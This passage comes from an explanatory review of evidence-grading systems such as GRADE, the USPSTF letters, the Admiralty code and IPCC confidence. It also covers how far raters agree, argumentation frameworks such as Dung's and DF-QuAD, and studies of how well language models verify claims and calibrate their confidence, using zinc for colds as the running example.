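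"Low" is a reasonable rating, but competent raters could defend "very low" or, if they accepted Hemilä and Chalker's explanation, a higher one. An assistant that retrieves only the abstract gets the grade but not the information needed to follow this argument.

### Other grading systems

Other fields need to grade claims that no randomised trial has tested, and even within medicine some grades measure something other than certainty.

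The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, gives each service a letter. The letter combines certainty with net benefit, meaning the benefits minus the harms:

- A: high certainty that the net benefit is substantial.
- B: high certainty that it is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial.
- C: at least moderate certainty that it is small.
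- D: moderate or high certainty that there is no net benefit, or that the harms outweigh the benefits.
- I: insufficient evidence to judge.

The evidence behind a D can be as strong as the evidence behind an A, so a model that treated A to D as a scale of declining evidence would seriously misinterpret D. GRADE avoids this problem by rating recommendations in a separate step. The GRADE Working Group describes a case study in which counting environmental damage would have reversed a recommendation to continue eating red meat at current levels, even with no change in the evidence on red meat and health.

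The Admiralty code, which intelligence services use, rates a report's source with a letter and its information with a number. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge. A 1 requires independent confirmation. Hemilä and Chalker's analysis of zinc reuses largely the same trials as the Cochrane review, so it could not confirm the Cochrane result.

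The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It rates agreement separately, as low, medium or high. Authors combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, using judgement rather than a formula. When they can estimate a probability, they use another set of terms with defined ranges, such as "likely" for at least 66%.

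| System | What it rates | A plausible rating for "zinc shortens colds" |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty about one outcome | Low (Cochrane's actual rating) |
| Task Force letters | Certainty and net benefit together | I, if treatments for colds were within its remit |
| Admiralty code | Source and information separately | A3: reliable source, possibly true |
| IPCC | Evidence and agreement, then confidence | Medium evidence, low agreement, low confidence |

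A program that imported claims from several of these systems would have to keep each label together with the name of its scale.

### How far trained raters agree

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same evidence. How often experts disagree matters for AI because a model can't reliably match expert grades more closely than experts match each other.

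Raters with the same four options will sometimes agree by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of ratings on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. If they agree on 70% of ratings and chance would produce 40%, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

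The most encouraging results come from Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. They asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability, measured on a similar scale, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the experts. Without GRADE, the experts agreed no better than the students. Having pairs discuss their ratings and reach a consensus did not improve reliability.

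Agreement was worse when reviewers graded their own large reviews. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers grade the evidence in three reviews of 48, 66 and 75 studies. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. The researchers could not calculate kappa for the third, where the pair agreed 58% of the time.

Agreement varied by domain. Kappa for inconsistency was 0.84 and 0.79 in two of the reviews, probably because reviewers could use I². For imprecision, it never exceeded 0.21. Reviewers often had no accepted threshold for an important effect, and sometimes had no pooled estimate. Core GRADE's flowcharts now give more guidance on imprecision, but some grading choices remain open. *Core GRADE 4* describes three reviews whose thresholds for calling a study "high risk" were one, two and three flawed items,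 and says the right number may be impossible to settle.

Gartlehner and colleagues found a reliability of 0.56, between these extremes, when pairs of researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, a study of software trained to assign grades, describes agreement between human graders as ranging from fair to substantial. Scoring a model against one reviewer's grades therefore counts some defensible answers as errors. A fairer test would measure whether the model disagrees with several raters more than they disagree with each other.

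### Can a grade be read as a probability?

GRADE does not assign percentages to its levels, so an assistant that states its confidence as a number needs some way to convert those levels into numbers. "Low certainty" does not mean "probably false", because a claim with weak evidence can be likely for other reasons.

One approach is to count how often results with each grade hold up. Researchers can rarely know the true effect of a treatment, so Gartlehner and colleagues used stability as a substitute. They recreated 160 earlier stages of 50 bodies of evidence that had eventually earned the top grade, and had researchers grade each stage. The share of results that held up matched experts' expectations for the moderate grade but not, as described earlier, for the top and bottom grades.

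The researchers then looked for percentages that would fit better within the ranges the experts had given. With 86% for high, 71% for moderate, 60% for low and 33% for very low, calibration became satisfactory under two of their three definitions of stability. These numbers may not be reliable enough to build into an assistant, because the researchers chose them after seeing the results. Every topic in the sample also ended up with strong evidence, and early findings on such topics may well be more durable than weak findings in general.

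*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, a study of 150 Cochrane reviews, suggests that the reasons for a grade may be more informative than the grade itself. Stability barely differed among the grades below high, but the share of stable results fell as the number of limitations rose, from 93% with none to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The groups are small, so this needs repeating. For the 28 results graded very low, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the stability rate runs from roughly 57% to 87%.

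Even a reliable stability rate would not be the probability that a claim is true. When reviewers update an analysis, they usually add new trials to the old ones, so the new result resembles the old one partly because both include the old trials. Any bias shared by all the trials would remain after the update.

Another approach is to calculate the probability from the estimate itself. Suppose a model wants the probability that zinc shortens colds by more than $t$ days. If errors follow a normal distribution and the model has no prior opinion about zinc, the calculation is:

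$$P(\text{true effect} > t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d - b - t}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}}\right)$$

The estimate $d$ is 2.37 days. Its standard error $s$, which measures random error, is about 0.94 days and comes from the width of the confidence interval. The average bias in zinc's favour is $b$, the uncertainty about that bias is $\tau$, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The review supplies $d$ and $s$ but not $b$ or $\tau$, so the last two rows below use invented values:

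| Assumption about bias | Shortens colds at all | Shortens colds by more than a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 93% |
| Averages zero, uncertain by 1.5 days | 91% | 78% |
| Averages one day in zinc's favour, uncertain by 1.5 days | 78% | 58% |

A model that used only the confidence interval would be 99% sure that zinc works, despite the low grade. The interval accounts for random error, whereas the grade also reflects problems such as poor randomisation and unexplained disagreement between trials. The same "low certainty" result can justify a probability anywhere from 58% to 99%, depending on the threshold and the assumed bias. These probabilities concern the average effect across the trials. Since the trials disagreed so much, the probability that a particular lozenge would help a particular person could be quite different.

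To replace the invented values, researchers would need to compare many low-graded estimates with later trials that were large, well run and independent of the original evidence. They would probably need to do this separately for each field and kind of problem, because poor blinding may distort a self-reported symptom far more than a count of deaths. The model would also need a prior probability, such as how often similar remedies work. Someone who knew that most cold remedies had failed in good trials should give a lower figure than any in the table's matching row.

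## How do argumentation frameworks weigh support against attack?

An argumentation framework records the objections and replies that a grade such as "low" leaves out. It is a graph of arguments that attack or support one another, with a rule for computing which arguments to accept, or how strongly to accept each one.

### From Toulmin to Dung

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an everyday argument into six parts. For zinc, they might be:

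- Claim: zinc shortens colds.
- Data: in eight trials, colds treated with zinc were 2.37 days shorter on average.
- Warrant, the step from data to claim: a difference between randomised groups shows the effect of the treatment.
- Backing, the reason to trust the warrant: chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike.
- Qualifier: "may".
- Rebuttal, a condition under which the claim fails: unless poorly run trials produced the difference.

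The zinc nanopublication described earlier kept only the claim and a link to the data. A GRADE rating is in effect a standardised qualifier. Toulmin's scheme helps a reader see which part of an argument an objection targets, but it has no procedure for deciding whether the claim still holds.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published such a procedure in 1995. His framework ignores what the arguments say and uses only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Take three arguments about zinc:

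- A: zinc shortens colds, because the pooled trials found shorter colds.
- B: the pooled result is unreliable, because the trials disagree widely.
- C: the disagreement is no reason for doubt, because it comes from mixing lozenges with nasal sprays.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. Dung's most cautious answer, the grounded extension, starts from an empty set and repeatedly collects every argument that the current set defends:

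$$F(S) = \{a : S \text{ attacks every attacker of } a\}$$

Nothing attacks C, so even the empty set defends it, and $F(\varnothing) = \{C\}$. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so $F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}$. Applying $F$ again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the claim about zinc is accepted.

Now add D: a review that pooled only lozenges still found wide disagreement. D attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so C falls, B stands and A falls. One new argument has reversed the verdict. If B and C attacked each other and there were no D, the grounded extension would be empty, because no argument would be free of attackers to begin with. (Dung also defined bolder extensions. The "preferred" ones would offer two rival positions, {A, C} and {B}.)

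This suits disputes in which an objection either defeats its target or fails, as some legal objections do. It suits medical evidence poorly because Dung's model can't represent a partial answer to an objection. Mixing lozenges with sprays might explain part of the disagreement between trials, but once C defeats B, A stands as firmly as if nobody had raised B. The model also has no direct way to record support, so a second, independent set of trials would add nothing to A.

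### Adding support and degrees

In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, "bipolar" means that an argument can support another as well as attack it. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before considering the arguments for and against it. A formula called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength.

A common choice is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues introduced in 2016. It first combines the strengths of all the attackers, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, into one number, and those of all the supporters, $s_1, \dots, s_m$, into another:

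$$v_a = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - a_i), \qquad v_s = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1 - s_j)$$

If an argument has no attackers, $v_a$ is 0, and likewise for supporters. The rule then moves the base score $v_0$ up or down:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s \end{cases}$$

In this example, the scores are invented. The claim that zinc shortens colds has a base score of 0.5. The pooled result of the trials supports it at 0.6, and laboratory work suggesting that zinc can slow the growth of cold viruses supports it at 0.5. Poor reporting of how some trials assigned people to groups attacks it at 0.4. The combined support is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. This exceeds the attack by 0.4, so the claim's score moves 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.7.

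In a deeper graph, the calculation starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards. If a counterargument with a strength of 0.5 attacked the complaint about reporting, the complaint would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the claim would rise to 0.8. In Dung's model, the same counterargument would eliminate the complaint.

Some frameworks also put weights on the links. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) interprets a base score as prior belief in an argument and a link's weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion. Weighting links by relevance resembles GRADE's treatment of indirectness. If someone wanted to know about lozenges and some of the pooled trials tested sprays, the link from the trials might get a weight of 0.5. Their strength would then count as 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the claim would end at 0.625.

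### Why strength is not probability

The 0.7 means that the claim started at the midpoint and that support outweighed attack by 0.4. It does not mean that 70% of claims with this score are true, because the calculation uses no record of past outcomes. Another reasonable formula, the "quadratic energy" that Yin and colleagues describe, gives 0.66 on the same scores. It adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers and squares the result before scaling it. Neither number is wrong, because neither formula is meant to estimate a frequency. Someone who wanted to treat strengths as probabilities would have to compare them with outcomes, as with any other measure of confidence.

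A Bayesian update does produce a probability, but it needs information that the framework lacks. For each piece of evidence, one must estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a supporter of strength $s$ turns up only $1 - s$ times as often when the claim is false. The supporters at 0.6 and 0.5 then have ratios of 2.5 and 2. Applying the same assumption in reverse gives the attacker at 0.4 a ratio of 0.6. If the three are independent and the claim starts at even odds, the calculation is:

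$$1 \times 2.5 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 3$$

Odds of three to one are a probability of 0.75, close to DF-QuAD's 0.7. The two methods drift apart as evidence accumulates:

| Evidence | DF-QuAD strength | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Supporters at 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus an attacker at 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus six more supporters at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

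DF-QuAD caps combined support at 1, so with that one attacker in place, no amount of support could raise the claim's score above 0.8. This ceiling is a fault when the support is eight independent lines of evidence, which ought to outweigh a modest doubt. If the eight were retellings of a single trial, the Bayesian figure would be far too high, and the ceiling would limit the error. Neither formula has a term for whether the sources are independent.

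### Letting a model write the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to build these graphs, which people rarely have time to draw by hand. Given a claim, the model writes a short argument for it and another against it. In separate prompts, the model rates each argument from 0% to 100% on how compelling and accurate it is. The claim itself gets a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate. DF-QuAD combines these scores into a strength for the claim, and the system labels the claim true if its strength exceeds 0.5. In a deeper version, each argument also gets a supporter and an attacker of its own.

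When the starting score is neutral and there is one argument on each side, the claim comes out true exactly when the supporting argument has the higher rating, so the framework only compares two numbers. If the model estimates the starting score instead, that estimate dominates the result. For example, if the model gives the claim 0.8, the attack must exceed the support by at least 0.375 to change the verdict.

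The ratings also don't fit the formula well. In DF-QuAD, a score of 0 means an argument has no force, but the prompt encourages moderate ratings when the model is uncertain. A supporting argument rated 50% because the model was uncertain would, if unopposed, raise a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.75.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and an eighth model on the medical set. The claims concerned common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical exam cases (MedClaim). The baselines included asking directly whether the claim was true and asking the model to reason step by step first. Some of the results, with one argument on each side, were:

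| Model and claims | Asked directly | Step by step | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

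Freedman and colleagues call the performance comparable to the baselines, which is a little generous. The best argumentative version beat the best baseline in six of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, and in only one with a neutral start. The models are old by now, but the results give no sign that better models benefit more, since GPT-4o, the strongest of them, gained nothing from the method. The results also cover only accuracy.

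### Contesting an answer

The main benefit Freedman and colleagues claim is contestability, meaning a user can dispute a particular step and change the result predictably. A model's written reasoning steps may not be what produced its answer, so correcting one may change nothing. With DF-QuAD, the arguments and scores fully determine the answer.

In one example, Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false because it had given the attacking argument a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, which would change the label to true. Freedman and colleagues proved that adding an argument for the claim, or raising the score of an existing one, never lowers the claim's strength, and that doing the same with an opposing argument never increases it.

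These guarantees cover the direction in which a claim's strength can change but not how much it changes. For example, adding a supporter changes nothing if another already has a strength of 1. The guarantees also hold whether or not a correction is sound, so someone who favors zinc and lowers the score of every objection would get the answer they want.

Yin and colleagues automate something close to this with an algorithm that takes a target strength for a claim and adjusts the weights on the links until the claim reaches it. That makes sense for their example of film recommendations, where the user's preferences determine the right answer, but a user's preferred answer isn't evidence for a factual claim. A contestable system therefore needs to record who changed which score and why, just as a nanopublication records its creator.

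*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a working web version. Users can change a score with a slider, add supporting or attacking arguments, or upload trusted documents for the model to draw on. The system stops at two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users. Neither Freedman's group nor Dejl's has yet measured whether users' corrections make the answers more accurate.

### Arguments from several models

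If a single model writes both sides, its blind spots affect both. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three small open models from different developers. Each builds its own tree, with up to three arguments under each point, and a program merges the trees. GPT-4o mini, which writes none of the arguments, rates them for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. DF-QuAD then computes the result.

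They compared this with the individual models, a majority vote, separate argument trees that vote, and GPT-4o mini on its own. These are the accuracies on the same kinds of claim as before, using the better of two ways of merging the trees:

| Method | Misconceptions | Multi-step | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates only the arguments (one layer) | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
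| GPT-4o mini answers alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim (two layers) | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.733 |

Merging the trees improved accuracy, but having GPT-4o mini rate the claim improved it more. When GPT-4o mini rated both the claim and the arguments, which came from weaker models, the merged tree beat a vote among three separate trees by 1 to 6 percentage points. Rating the claim as well as the arguments added about 13 points on average. When GPT-4o mini rated only the arguments, the system was 9 to 18 points less accurate than GPT-4o mini answering alone.

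Ng and colleagues also tried a free-form debate in which two of the small models argued and GPT-4o mini picked the winner. When Llama and Phi debated common misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 0.594 to 0.842 depending on which model opened and which side each took. MArgE scored about 0.82 with the same pair, so a fixed formula was more dependable than a judge reading a transcript, though the best debate was slightly more accurate. This study, too, measured accuracy rather than calibration.

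### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, did measure calibration, but on a different kind of claim, that an AI agent succeeded at a long task such as fixing a software bug. Their method borrows from assurance cases, the structured arguments engineers use to justify the claim that a system is safe.

A model splits the claim "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims that must all be true for the task to have succeeded. For a bug fix, two of these might be "the bug is gone" and "nothing else broke". The model then searches the record of the agent's actions and attaches evidence to each small claim, labelled as supporting it, undermining it or leaving it unverified. In a separate prompt for each small claim, the model reads the evidence and assigns the claim a probability. A program then multiplies the probabilities,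 so five small claims at 0.95 each give 0.77 overall.

Unlike DF-QuAD, this calculation is meant to produce a probability. Multiplying is correct if the small claims are independent given the record and together are equivalent to the original claim.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 task records from agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table compares using the graph with asking the model for a probability. Qwen-3.8 27B made the estimates in both cases, and the ECE uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

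| Tasks | Agents' success rate | ECE: asked, graph | Brier score: asked, graph | AUC: asked, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 73% | 0.18, 0.09 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.66, 0.57 |
| Office workflows | 39% | 0.49, 0.13 | 0.47, 0.24 | 0.60, 0.62 |
| Long tasks with supplied skills | 49% | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.24 | 0.65, 0.65 |

Calibration improved a lot, but discrimination hardly improved, and for software repair it got worse. The graph's Brier scores are barely better than the scores of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25 that an estimator would get by always stating the average success rate for each kind of task. That estimator would need to know the success rates in advance, while the graph method needs no labelled examples. This makes the graph method useful, but it gives the user limited help in telling good runs from bad ones.

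An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, helps explain the gain. On development data, asking a model to reason in the style of a graph gave an ECE of 0.38. Building the graph and then asking for one overall probability gave 0.35, so the graph itself contributed little. Rating each small claim separately and multiplying the ratings gave 0.10.

King and colleagues applied different formulas to the same ratings for office workflows and found that the choice greatly affected expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. Averaging the ratings gave an ECE of 0.51, taking the lowest gave 0.28 and multiplying them gave 0.13. Models asked directly were far too confident, and multiplying numbers below 1 always lowers the result, so part of the improvement may be that multiplication happened to reduce overconfident scores by about the right amount.

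Two further results fit this explanation. When GPT-5.6 Sol built and rated the graphs for office workflows, its average confidence was only 0.15, although the agents succeeded 39% of the time. Three models judged that its graphs contained more overlapping claims than Qwen's, and multiplying the ratings of overlapping claims penalises the same doubt twice. The second result is that temperature scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a single number that softens or sharpens every stated probability, cut the ECE of direct questioning from 0.49 to 0.16 on office workflows and from 0.41 to 0.14 on the long tasks. The graph method still did better after the same scaling, at 0.07 and 0.06, so overconfidence explains only part of its advantage.

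Such a graph once gave a low estimate for a task that had succeeded. The agent tried to set a support case to a status that the system did not allow, got an error and corrected it. The graph included the error as undermining evidence but left out the correction. The claim that the agent had followed policy received 0.10, and the overall estimate fell to 0.08. In Dung's terms, the graph lacked the argument that defeats the attacker. A user could still trace the low number to that one step, check the record and overrule the estimate.

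### When one model supplies both arguments and scores

A model that writes arguments from memory adds no outside evidence. Writing them might still help it apply what it learned in training, as step-by-step reasoning sometimes does, but the accuracy results show little sign of this.

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, come closest to testing calibration in this setting. They reused Freedman's claims with three small models. They also corrected a flaw in the original prompt, which instructed the model to write an attack only if the claim might be true. This instruction could suppress attacks on claims the model judged false.

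Half the claims are true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. On common misconceptions, with one argument on each side, GPT-4o mini's Brier score improved from 0.170 when the claim started at a neutral score to 0.135 when the model estimated that starting score too. The same change raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.626 to 0.664, but its Brier score worsened from 0.217 to 0.253, just above the 0.25 baseline. If the model supplying the scores is overconfident, the framework's results will be too.

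Zhou and colleagues also tried three other ways of scoring an argument, all based on generating it ten times and measuring how much the versions agreed. Asking the model for a score was the most accurate method, or statistically indistinguishable from it, in all 36 configurations. This is likely because a model can produce the same bad argument ten times, so agreement doesn't show whether an argument is good. Every configuration used arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would have been better calibrated without them.

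King and colleagues' method also uses one model to build the graph and rate the claims, and in that case calibration did improve. But that model had a detailed record of what the agent did, including test results and error messages. For a claim about zinc, the equivalent record would be the trials themselves.

Some systems build their arguments from outside evidence. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) constructs a bipolar framework from retrieved documents. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni) uses several agents to bring evidence for and against a prediction. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes that earlier forecasting systems never studied how best to divide evidence among agents because they worked as single agents.

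Systems that retrieve their evidence must also decide what counts as one argument. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) criticises ArgRAG for treating each retrieved chunk of a document as a single argument. If the chunk is the abstract of the 2024 zinc review, which contains a two-day estimate and its low grade, labelling it "supports" loses the caveat, while labelling it "attacks" loses the finding. To keep both, a system would have to split the passage into a supporting argument and a score, which it could base on the reviewers' grade.

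## How well do models judge certainty from plain text?

Attaching a reviewer's grade to a passage is worth the effort only if models can't already judge the evidence by reading it. A model given graded claims therefore has to judge evidence better than one reading ordinary studies and search results without labels.

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

One way to test such a model is to give it the studies behind a systematic review and see whether it reaches the reviewers' conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) does this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model reads the abstract of each relevant study, or the full text where it is freely available, and answers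 "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the results but could not draw a conclusion, while "insufficient data" means they had too little to analyse.

The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Extra medical training did not improve performance and usually reduced it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not consistently better than others. Models larger than about 70 billion parameters did little better than models of that size.

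The models were less accurate when reviewers had given the evidence a lower GRADE certainty rating. They did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". This is a serious mistake because "no difference" is a finding about the treatment, whereas "uncertain effect" means there is no finding.

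All 24 models gave the wrong answer to a question comparing daily testing with ten days of isolation for schoolchildren and staff who had been near someone with COVID-19. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain. Many test results for staff were missing, and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from about 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. It had the full text but did not mention the missing results or the width of the interval. It also used the figures for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

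Models also sometimes expressed too much uncertainty. In one case, two trials had tested drains after surgery, and one of them contained contradictory results. The reviewers pooled the trials and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 noted the conflict and answered "uncertain effect", when it should have pooled the results too.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism. The school example supports them, but some of their other evidence is less clear. Questions with weak evidence are more likely to have "uncertain effect" as the right answer, so the fall in accuracy and the reluctance to choose that answer are partly the same finding. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, they checked whether DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer from that study alone. They report that the same model was right 92% of the time when every study agreed and 41% of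 the time when none did, which is not surprising, because a model that reads each study correctly usually reads them correctly together.

MedEvidence tests whether models notice that evidence is too weak for any conclusion, but not whether they can tell low certainty from high. When reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the right answer was "lower". For zinc and the length of colds, a model would get full marks for "lower" with or without the "may". Polzak and colleagues also left out findings where reviewers reported a difference but said they were very uncertain about it.

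### Telling models to grade the studies

Perhaps the models could judge the evidence but needed to be told to. To check, Polzak and colleagues wrote a second prompt that asked the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer. The model had to summarise each study, giving its design, the number and type of patients, and a level of evidence from a standard table. Levels ran from 1a, for a review of consistent randomised trials, to 5, for expert opinion. The model then answered the question from its own summaries.

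DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and several other strong models also got worse. Only the five weakest models improved. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, so the grading had not corrected the models' lack of scepticism.

This does not show that grades are harmful, because the prompt changed two things at once. The model had to grade the studies and also work from summaries instead of the originals, and a summary can omit the number that settles the question. The table was also a poor guide to certainty. It mostly ranked studies by design, and Cochrane reviews mostly pool randomised trials, so many studies would land on the same one or two levels. It also left out inconsistency and imprecision, which a GRADE rater judges across all the trials together. The grades that failed were rough ones the model made up as it went along. Grades from reviewers who had examined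 all the trials might work better.

The models tested in MedEvidence are now old. Tests of GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, have given mixed results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 correctly classified the quality of the evidence for 38.8% of questions based on systematic review abstracts, only slightly better than the much smaller GPT-4o mini at 32.1%. GPT-5 did worst when the correct answer was that there was no evidence.

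*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more encouraging results from comparing models with specialists who appraised papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5's ratings were close to the experts', though slightly stricter on papers' reliability and strength of evidence. But GPT-5 missed contradictions and problems with methods that the experts caught. A model can apparently give a reasonable score without noticing the flaws that should determine it. That may be good enough for sorting many papers, but it is risky when a single flaw is decisive, as the missing test results were in the school trial.

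### Rating a claim without its evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open models without giving them any studies to read, which is roughly the position of an assistant answering from memory. Each model saw a single clinical claim and had to rate the evidence for it as high, moderate, low or very low. Six models gave unusable replies, for example by choosing the same grade almost every time. The median accuracy of the other sixteen was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Showing the models eight graded examples first did not improve the median.

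Tayebi Arasteh also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence. A linear readout scores each grade by taking a weighted sum of these numbers. After training on 14,425 graded claims, the readout picked the right grade for about 47% of new ones.

The readout mostly detected the vocabulary of the claims, so it gives little support to the idea that the models know how strong the evidence is but fail to say so. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would score 48.5% and beat the typical readout. The readout did pick up some information, with an average AUC of 0.72 over the four grades. But a simple classifier that only counted words and strings of letters reached 0.79, and adding the activations to it made it worse.

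The readout also failed to work across grading systems. The grades came from three systems: the US Preventive Services Task Force's letters, a similar body's ratings of community health programmes, and a score for individual trials. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two systems and tested it on the third, the AUC was 0.52, about chance. A readout that tracked evidence strength in general would have done better.

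The grades themselves also cast doubt on both the 22.2% and the 47%. About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked its trials by risk of bias and labelled the top band "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". These labels are relative to the database and, unlike GRADE ratings, apply to single trials. A model that followed GRADE and started a randomised trial at "high" would always be marked wrong on the Trialstreamer claims, because none of them could get that label.

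Roughly three-quarters of the claims labeled "high" are practices that trials later overturned, mostly from Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of reversals. They are labeled with the grade they seemed to deserve before the reversal, so a model that answered "low" because of the reversal would be marked wrong.

The grades that these open models produce from memory had almost no correlation with the assigned ones (a median of −0.03), which is a reason to ignore them. The experiment does not show that models cannot grade evidence, because few doctors could guess from one sentence how a trial's risk of bias ranked within a database. Tayebi Arasteh did not test any closed models, and says that better prompts or light training might narrow the gap.

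A model's opinion of a piece of evidence may not show how that evidence affects its answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a contentious question and two web paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". They recorded which paragraph the answer followed, then repeated the test with the order reversed. Separately, they asked the models whether each paragraph was convincing. The paragraphs that models called convincing had little to do with the ones that swayed their answers. Those models are several generations old, but the method is still useful. To find out whether a model uses an evidence grade, researchers should change the grade and see whether the answer changes, because the model's own account may be wrong.

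### What retrieved text does to confidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that good evidence made models more confident in right answers, as it should, for every model and question set in the study. But useless text often has the same effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured the stated confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked factual questions and retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4 for every model.

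To find the cause, Liu and colleagues had another model write unhelpful passages, then added two of them to a passage that contained the right answer. The models became more confident when the added passages were irrelevant, and also when they were on topic but did not answer the question. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, the models mostly picked one answer and were about as confident as they had been with the correct passage alone, though their calibration got much worse. A person who read one source saying 1902 and two saying 1910 would probably hesitate.

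Measures that don't rely on the model's own statement have a similar weakness. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) studied seven of them, some based on the probabilities a model gives to its words and others on how much ten sampled answers disagree. On questions about little-known subjects, one measure of disagreement for Mistral 7B was 0.48 without a document. It fell to 0.03 with a document that contained the answer, which is reasonable, but it also fell to 0.05 with an irrelevant one.

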